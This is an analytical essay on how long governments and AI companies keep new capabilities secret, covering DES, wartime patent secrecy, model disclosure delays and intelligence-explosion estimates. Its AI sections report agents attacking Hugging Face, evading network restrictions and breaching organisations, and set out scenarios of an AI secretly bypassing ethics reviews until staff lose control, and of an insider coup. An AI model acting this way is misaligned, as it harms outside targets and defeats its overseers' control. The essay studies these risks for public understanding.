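*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that Coppersmith and his IBM colleagues designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis, which would need more than 10^14 chosen messages to break it. The government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the US National Security Agency, IBM kept quiet because the technique could break many other ciphers. The undisclosed reasons concerned making DES stronger, though outsiders suspected that the silence concealed a deliberate weakness. Academics began publishing the method in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM knew it. Two of them, Biham and Shamir, note in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith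 told them of IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before their book went to the publisher.

The secret work protected users of DES without their knowing it, but it did not help designers of other ciphers. It is also hard to predict from these two cases how quickly open research will catch up with a secret, because it took about three years in one and sixteen in the other, though both were in the same decade and branch of mathematics.

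### When governments conceal or reveal

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) offers a theory of why states keep some military capabilities secret and show others off. It focuses on capabilities that may stop working once an enemy knows about them. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles may not. A government that hides such a method keeps the method useful in war but can't use it to deter anyone.

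Green and Long expect a state's decision to conceal or reveal a capability to depend on whether the government could replace it if it stopped working and how easily the adversary could respond. They expect states to conceal a unique capability that an enemy could easily counter, and to be more willing to reveal a replaceable one when the enemy would struggle to respond. Their detailed case study is American tracking of Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

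*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives two shorter examples. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way of interfering with Soviet command systems, called CANOPY WING. It kept this secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted their radio conversations, which allowed it to expose Soviet lies about the attack. The interception was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures.

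The theory fits three of the six programmes well. Germany could have changed its ciphers if it had learned of Colossus, and cipher designers could have defended against differential cryptanalysis as IBM had, so concealment was the obvious choice in both cases. The F-117 was harder to counter. By 1988, when the government acknowledged the aircraft, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for defeating stealth. Green and Long think the United States had let the Soviets know that stealth worked while misleading them about how. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) likewise says that a government can reveal what a weapon does and still hide its technical details. He adds that forces may perform badly with a secret weapon because they have never practised with it in realistic conditions.

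Public-key cryptography fits the theory less well. The method works even when an eavesdropper knows how it operates, so publishing it would not have stopped it working. GCHQ may have worried that other countries would use it to protect their own messages from British codebreakers. The theory's two conditions do not capture this danger of technology spreading well. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this kind of risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange over the theory. Habit probably mattered too. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally release secrets only after it is clear that keeping them can bring no further benefit.

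The other two programmes fall partly outside the theory. A hydrogen bomb remains destructive after an enemy hears of it, and Truman announced an attempt to build one, not an existing capability. The Soviet Union had a simpler reason to hide Biopreparat, since it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Six cases chosen for their interest also cannot properly test a theory. Green and Long explain what governments want their rivals to know, but the public usually finds out incidentally, at a time chosen for other reasons.

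### Ordinary secrets: wartime patents

The economist Daniel Gross studied secrecy on a much larger scale. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. It issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal, and anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked prison. On 30 November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the orders at once, except those on atomic energy and a few others.

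Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced 8,475 of the secret applications and left out the Manhattan Project's patents. He compared the effects of longer and shorter secrecy, which varied because the orders ended together. An invention from 1940 might stay secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. Simply comparing secret inventions with open ones would have been misleading because officials had picked the more important inventions to hide. Later patents cited the secret ones over one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross also checked patents that officials had considered hiding but had left open.

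The secrecy orders succeeded in hiding the inventions. Gross took new words from the titles of wartime patents and counted how often they appeared in books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. After the orders ended, words from the secret patents became markedly more common, while words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open did not. This evidence is indirect, since a word can appear in print without anyone understanding the invention, but it suggests that thousands of inventors and their employers mostly kept quiet.

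Secrecy also did harm, most of all to small firms without a government customer. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Gross attributes the gap to a missing generation of follow-on inventions, because it appeared in patents filed three or four years later and then faded. He found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share secret work with other trusted firms. Companies that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, in some cases until at least 1960.

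He also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

For most of these inventions the extra delay was modest. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the time taken to grant patents filed in 1940 and 1941, and almost nothing by 1945. By 1950 the office had granted 93% of the secret patents it would eventually grant, though two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. Most delays were short because the war ended and officials decided to release everything by default. A contemporary noted that when officials had reviewed secrecy orders one at a time, they tended to play it safe and leave them in place.

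### The cases nobody can study

Historians write about the Manhattan Project because it ended dramatically. Secret programmes that failed or produced only minor improvements attract far less attention. Famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often the public learns of a secret technology through a catastrophe or a surprise attack. Gross's patent data help correct this bias, but they cover only inventions that somebody tried to patent.

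A second bias works in the opposite direction, because nobody can count the secrets that governments and companies are still keeping. Suppose three programmes succeed in 1970 and stay secret for 5, 20 and 60 years. A historian writing in 2026 knows about only the first two and calculates an average delay of 12.5 years, but the true average is just over 28. The bias is worse in cryptography because, by Ellis's account of his profession, agencies have the most reason to keep the most useful secrets.

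Even Gross's unusually good records don't show how many inventions are still secret. Of the 8,475 secret applications he traced, the Patent Office had granted 6,353 by 1979. The rest were either abandoned or still secret. Gross doubts that many remain secret today but says it is hard to be sure. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, claimed that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has verified this, and he may have been referring to British work or to a discovery that is still classified.

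These biases make it unsafe to calculate a typical warning time from the known cases. It is safer to ask what the cases with little or no warning had in common.

Colossus and the atomic bomb were both ready for use almost as soon as they worked, and the governments that had them were at war. Each government also believed that part of the technology's value depended on surprise or on the enemy's ignorance. A developer in that position has a reason to stay silent until the technology begins to have effects, which happens soon after it works.

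The public got more warning when people outside the programme could reach the same result and were free to publish it, as with public-key cryptography, though this may take many years, as it did with differential cryptanalysis. It also got more warning about the hydrogen bomb, because officials other than the weapon builders knew enough to discuss it and some wanted the president to speak about it publicly. A gap between success and use also helped. The F-117 flew in secret for about seven years, but the public still learned of it more than two years before the Gulf War.

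## How long AI companies wait before they disclose new capabilities

AI companies disclose new capabilities quickly compared with how long militaries keep secrets. The public learned of new models between a few days and about seven months after their developers first had them, in the cases where outsiders can date both events. But there are only a handful of such cases, and most of the dates come from the companies.

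### When models existed and when the public heard

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of AI models, proposes recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the day customers can first use it on the developer's servers, the day the developer publishes its weights (the internal numbers that let others run their own copy), and the day a given kind of user can actually run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened it to customers on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. Few people could use them, since Moonshot recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised chips.

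All four dates fall on or after the announcement, so they cannot show how long the developer waited before announcing the system. The table below adds what outsiders know about when each system first existed.

| System | Existed by | Public disclosure | Public access | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | March 2023 | 6½ to 7½ months |
| Mathematics olympiad model (OpenAI) | Mid-July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | None planned for several months | About 3 days |
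| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 by leak, 7 April officially | Selected partners only | 30 days, or 42 without the leak |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Unknown |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned | At least 30 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026, in stages | Unknown |
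| Unreleased mathematics model (OpenAI) | September 2026 | September 2026, with 722 manuscripts on 6 October | None | Unknown |
| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | November 2026 | November 2026 | None | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Not before June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | About 5 months at most |

GPT-4 has the longest delay between training and announcement for which both dates are known. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, dates the end of its training to August 2022. OpenAI announced the model on 14 March 2023 and, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), said it had spent six months aligning it, which means training it to be accurate and to refuse harmful requests. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also gives six months as the time GPT-4 was available inside the company. The August version may have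 been less capable than the one OpenAI released, so the delay for some abilities could be shorter. OpenAI released ChatGPT with an older model in November 2022, so the public spent that winter debating a system that OpenAI had already surpassed.

OpenAI disclosed a new capability much more quickly in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that month's olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contestants, who are among the world's best school mathematicians, had finished their exams only three days earlier. Wei's colleague Noam Brown wrote that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that this result was brand new and had surprised many researchers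 at OpenAI. However, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) reports that a three-person team began the work a few months before the contest, so the team may have had partial successes that it did not announce.

People could read about this ability before they could use it. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that Wei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not expect to release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

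Claude Mythos Preview became public by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that early signs during training suggested it would be very capable, so the company, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using it on 24 February. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a data leak had revealed the model. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, which made the leak credible 12 days before the official announcement on 7 April.

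In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, so they could strengthen their defences. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release, Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, plus safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When a user asks for help with hacking, the safeguards pass the request to an older model. In June, ordinary users therefore still lacked the ability that had worried Anthropic in the spring, although they had known about it for more than two months.

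OpenAI gave notice of GPT-6 Astra 27 days before it began releasing the model, while it was still unsure what the model could do. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest risk level, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). The release began on 3 September, according to AFP in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the company had had Astra by 7 August.

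The newest disclosures concern mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). The same model was behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites both episodes as public evidence of how powerful the companies' internal models have become.

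OpenAI warned that some of its manuscripts could contain errors, and other mathematicians need to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis carefully. A company can therefore announce a capability before first achieving it, which makes the disclosure delay negative. Such an announcement warns the public early but may be a false alarm.

Most commercial launches don't show how long the company had the model before releasing it. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of each other that month. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) presents the company's three new Gemini models as products that people can start using, which is normally all customers want to know. A model's training data sometimes gives a clue. Fable 5.2's knowledge extends to June 2026, so Anthropic cannot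 have finished it before then and had it for at most about five months before releasing it on 9 November.

### The three-to-nine-month estimate

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability publicly about three to nine months after it first exists. The guess appears in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which gives no data to support it.

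GPT-4 falls in the upper half of this range, but it is a poor test because Kokotajlo knew about it when he made the estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another older case, roughly fits the range. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and an improved one in October, so the gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine if he meant the October one.

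In the two later cases where both dates are known, the wait was under three months. It was a matter of days for the olympiad result and 42 days for Mythos Preview, counting to the official announcement rather than the leak. The 42 days start on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely, but the capability may have existed earlier. For the wait to fall within Kokotajlo's range, it would have to have existed by about 7 January, seven weeks before staff began using it widely. This is possible, since Anthropic noticed the model's strength during training, but nothing published confirms it.

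The estimate that companies ordinarily wait three to nine months before disclosing a new capability remains plausible, although some have clearly disclosed sooner. These quick disclosures do not show that companies have become more open, because a company has more reason to say how old a result is when it announces within days than when it has waited eight months.

Kokotajlo also expected the delay to grow once a company had an AI system as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, because its leaders would try to keep the system secret while using it to build better ones. No company has announced such a system, so the prediction is untested. But Mills reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal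 use only. The sources did not say when the unreleased models first worked.

### How long companies took to report incidents

People also learn what AI systems can do from incidents in which a system does something dangerous. Companies face a different decision about whether to announce these incidents, because doing so brings them no customers. The table gives the dates of several incidents that became public in 2026.

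| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic runs contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | The public, 14 August 2026 | About 15 months from the start, 4 from the end |
| Claude models breach three organisations during evaluations | From April 2026 | The public, 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months from the earliest |
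| Google's incident | May 2026 | The public, when Google confirmed it in September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | The US government, 10 September 2026 | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | The public, 16 July 2026 | 3 to 5 days |
| OpenAI agent gets around network restrictions | 20 September 2026 | The public, by 25 September 2026 | 5 days at most |

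The delay before a company discloses a new capability has two parts, the time it takes to notice the capability and the time it then takes to tell anyone. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows why the two should be considered separately. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI acknowledged its role before the end of the month. The public learned of the attack quickly because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it.

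Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), from a site hostile to such warnings, recalls that the models involved in the attack included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model at the time. The attack came close to the worst case for public warning, in which people learn of a capability from its effects.

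In the slower cases, the dates alone do not prove concealment. Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), but the earliest might have gone unnoticed for weeks. A month later, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to better-isolated systems and paused some training for several weeks. To judge the company's candour, one would need to know when its staff first understood what had happened.

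The delay in disclosing the missing filters is harder to explain by late detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the end of the problem to April 2026. If Anthropic ended it deliberately, the company knew about it by then and took about four months to tell the public, in a risk report published on 14 August. The Next Web considers the missing filters the most serious matter in the report, though most of the press led with other news from it.

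In the Medicare case, 84 days passed before the government, rather than the public, learned of the access. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed incidents on US government sites over the summer. If the Medicare portal was among them, the public learned of the access roughly two weeks after the government did.

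OpenAI reported the September breach of its network restrictions within days. It had a practical reason to do so, because it was also pausing work on its most capable models. The full length of the pause, from 20 September to 1 October, became public more slowly. *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (unwire.hk, 2026) traces those dates to an OpenAI statement of 18 November.

### Why companies keep quiet

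Competition is the most obvious motive for delaying disclosure. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The rest gave mixed answers, for example that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the full ones. Some thought a company could speed up its own research by keeping a model private. One mentioned the risk of *distillation*, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers.

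The risk of distillation, in which rivals train their own models on another model's answers, gives a company reason to withhold a model but little reason to hide its existence, because rivals cannot copy answers they have never seen. However, announcing a model reveals that its capabilities are feasible, which may spur rivals on. OpenAI considered this danger before launching GPT-4. It consulted forecasters, who expected that a later launch and quieter publicity would reduce the pressure on other companies to race. It is unclear whether their advice lengthened the delay.

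Kokotajlo also expects fear of outsiders to matter. He thinks the leaders of an advanced project would worry about public backlash and, privately, about someone shutting down or slowing the project. Groves and his colleagues had similar worries about Congress. The motive is believable, but the delays in the first table are little evidence for it, since months of safety testing would produce the same delays. OpenAI attributes the six months it spent on GPT-4 to safety work, and a critic who suspects another reason would need internal documents to prove it.

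Companies have a more defensible reason to withhold details when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because describing those flaws would help attackers until someone repairs them. Anthropic says that it restricted access to Mythos Preview largely for this reason, and that its own safety policy did not require it to. It still published a long account of the model's abilities at the same time.

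Companies sometimes delay disclosure for commercial reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning* quotes leaked drafts in which Anthropic described the model as very expensive to run and said it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release. A company may also prefer to announce a product when customers can buy it. Outsiders can't tell these delays from ones meant to keep a capability secret for strategic reasons.

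### Why companies announce early

Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, who could not win customers or recruits by announcing the atomic bomb, AI companies can gain both from publicity, and they also compete for credit. Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that the olympiad's organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July before sharing their results. OpenAI announced its gold medal nine days before that date. Google DeepMind announced its own two days after OpenAI, so OpenAI might have lost the credit for being first if it had waited.

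Wei's announcement also praised his colleagues by name. Such publicity helps researchers' careers, so a company that silenced its staff might find it harder to hire the best people.

AI companies have to publicise their models to sell them, and the November launches show how closely the companies watch each other. Investors also want evidence of progress, and Anthropic is now listed on the stock exchange. These pressures encourage companies to announce strengths, and sometimes to exaggerate them, so they do not guarantee accurate warnings. Freedom Bunker introduced the employees' fears about unreleased models as more scaremongering, and some readers will react the same way to any alarming claim from a company that is selling a product.

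Companies may also disclose progress to influence policy. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and called for common limits across the industry. Altman said he hoped this transparency would help companies agree on limits. A company that wanted only to stay ahead would have little reason to publish such figures, unless it thought they would discourage rivals or impress investors.

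Companies have strong motives to publicize a model that can win a medal or attract customers. Their motives are much weaker when a model's main use is AI research inside the company, because the company then benefits without selling anything and an announcement mostly helps rivals. The researchers who expected companies to keep models internal were asked about this second kind of model.

### Successes that nobody announces

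The first table cannot include capabilities that companies have never announced, however long they have had them. The known delays are therefore a biased sample, as were the known delays for government secrets.

The public learned of Anthropic's Model 2 through a risk report that the company published on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. Anthropic had no plan to release the model, so there would have been no launch to reveal it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff used it heavily for coding, for generating data, and for tasks it carried out with little supervision. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then Anthropic's strongest publicly known model.

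Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Most are presumably minor variants that would not interest outsiders. But outsiders cannot tell how many were as capable as Model 2, or whether any had an ability the company has not mentioned.

Disclosing a model does not always reveal how far its developer has got. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Model 2. It admitted that it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If a developer's tests cannot detect an improvement, even its own staff may be unable to say when the first success occurred.

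## How quickly an AI success could have large effects

Whether the public gets any warning of a new AI capability depends partly on how quickly it affects people outside the company that developed it. The atomic bomb was used 21 days after its first test because the Army had already built the factories and trained the crews. An AI company that has just finished training a model is in a somewhat similar position, since it already has the computers to run the model.

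The company could then run a very large number of copies, offer the model to the public through existing products, or use it privately to develop better AI.

### Running many copies

In the summer of 1945 Groves could expect only a few new bombs a month, because each one needed its own uranium or plutonium. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a company can load it onto as many chips as it has. The number of copies it can run at once is

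copies = available computing rate ÷ computing rate one copy needs

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Its computers then perform about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. If one running copy needs 10^13 operations a second, the same computers can run about 5.8 million copies at once. Chips usually do less useful work running a model than training one, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the company could run about 580,000 copies.

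These round numbers are illustrative, and a very large model might need far more than 10^13 operations a second. But a company also has more computing power than a single training run uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. If the same share applied here, the company's average research capacity over the year would be nearly three times the rate of the training run. The company would have to interrupt its experiments to use all of that capacity to run copies of the model.

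The number of copies is a poor guide to what they can achieve. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) notes that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would hardly change the world. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so half a million of them are not like half a million people with different training. Copying matters most for work that divides into separate pieces, such as searching millions of programs for security flaws. A company could be doing such work on an enormous scale within a week of its model first managing it.

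### Reaching people through existing products

AI companies already have products with over a billion weekly users. The model usually runs on the company's servers, so the company can replace it overnight without asking anyone to install anything.

Computing power limits how quickly an AI success can have large effects. If a billion people each used one copy for ten minutes a week, the company would need to run about a million copies at once, on average. It could do so if it had the capacity for 5.8 million copies, but not if it had the capacity for only 580,000. A company with an expensive new model may therefore have to ration it, even without a safety reason.

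People can also have access to a model for a long time before it has large effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. The survey is a weak guide to the newest models, since firms had much less capable ones for most of those three years. But it suggests that the delay between release and large economic effects has been years, presumably because firms have to reorganise their work before they gain much from AI.

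Criminals have less to reorganise than offices do, so someone who wants to use a model for fraud or hacking can start on the day it is released. The public learns of the product by that day at the latest, so it might have years of warning before AI transforms office work but almost none before a wave of attacks.

### Doing AI research behind closed doors

A company can use its model for AI research without releasing it or having any customers. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that goes from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Given the copying calculation, that number is more plausible than it sounds.

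They also work through a more modest example. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance to a third each year. Suppose a company's AI researchers raise this annual gain from threefold to ninefold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the company would make what used to be a year's progress in six months. If it uses each improved model to help develop the next, the pace could rise again. Outsiders might notice nothing, because the gains would come from software and wouldn't require new data centres.

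In one of two harmful scenarios that Stix and colleagues describe, a company gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so its developers give it more computing power and more freedom. Ethics reviews and disagreements among staff slow it down, and it succeeds more often when it secretly bypasses them, so its training rewards evasion. By the time anyone notices, copies may be running throughout the company and staff may be unable to regain control.

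In the other scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's best model and use it for persuasion, intelligence work and eventually a coup. A conventional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but this one would need only a few.

Both scenarios are speculative. They require AI systems that can manage long projects with little help, and colleagues or supervisors who miss the warning signs for a long time. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. It points out that before a model is released, thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and the model itself could pursue goals nobody intended. A safety test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. Training is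 also harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers, but thieves can still steal it while the company keeps a copy.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model, which supports METR's point that a model can harm outsiders before any of them can use it. METR adds that secrecy makes such risks worse because people who don't know they face them cannot prepare. For example, people can be suspicious of photographs if they know that a model can make perfectly realistic fakes.

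*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gave dates for the automation of AI research. According to Stix and colleagues, it estimated that AI could make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, and that by early 2027 automated researchers could be almost as good as the best human research engineers, though only as good as a below-average scientist at judging which ideas to pursue. Kokotajlo's later forecasts are slower. His organisation, AI Futures Project, tracks the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In 2026 he brought his median date for this forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

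### When progress feeds on itself

AI that does AI research creates a feedback loop, but the loop does not have to speed up. Each improvement makes the AI more productive at research, while the remaining improvements become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped a good deal but can't be repeated.

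A simple model shows which force wins. Let S be the level of the software, for instance how much a company can achieve with a fixed amount of computing, and let R be all the research anyone has done so far. Suppose that

S = R^r

If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, it makes it only about 1.4 times as good. Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to S. Each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before, but the researchers work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

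2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly the recent pace of efficiency gains in language models according to Eth and Davidson (2025) in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 90 months |
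| 1 | The same | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 20 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 16 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 15 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Researchers call it a *software intelligence explosion* when progress speeds up without additional hardware. Taken literally, the model with r = 2 implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, so it must stop being accurate at some point. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

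The six months in the table may also be too long. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then jump to a faster pace whatever the value of r, and r would determine how the pace changed after that.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which implies that r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill made new estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) puts the central values of these estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

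The ranges around these values are wide and include numbers below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research by the number of published papers, which they acknowledge is a poor measure. Language models, for example, rely on a technique that came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work behind them.

They also tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth in staff and computing. With their figures for annual growth, and a weight of 0.67 on computing, the calculation is

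r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The top number is the growth of software efficiency, 1.3 is the growth of computing, and 0.85 is the growth of staff. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate r at about 1, because they assume that software efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. Both estimates are so close to 1 that a small error could put them on the wrong side of it. In the first estimate, r would reach 1 if software growth were only about 5% higher.

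Computing power could matter more than all of this. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips. In a standard economic formula that gives computing a weight of two-thirds, doubling only the number of researchers raises research output by just 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this weighting would cut every estimate of r to a third of its value, putting them all below 1.

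Progress could still be rapid without an explosion. If computing held back the r = 2 case in this way, each doubling would take about 12% longer than the last, and four doublings would take about 29 months instead of 15. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a more pessimistic formula, in which a fixed amount of computing limits the speed of progress however many researchers there are. With the values the paper considers, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so an improvement that now takes six months would take six days.

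In reply to the computing objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips would support more and more of them. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but nobody knows whether they have to.

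Tasks that only people can do might also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the acceleration of AI progress is limited by either growth in effective computing or the decline in the share of research that needs humans, whichever is slower. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about the parts of an AI system. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

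Forecasts of the size of an explosion rest on even weaker evidence. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 analysis by Davidson and Houlden, complained that half the inputs to an important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like findings. The same caution applies to the table above, which is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on r.

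### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They roughly estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

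Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Gains of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

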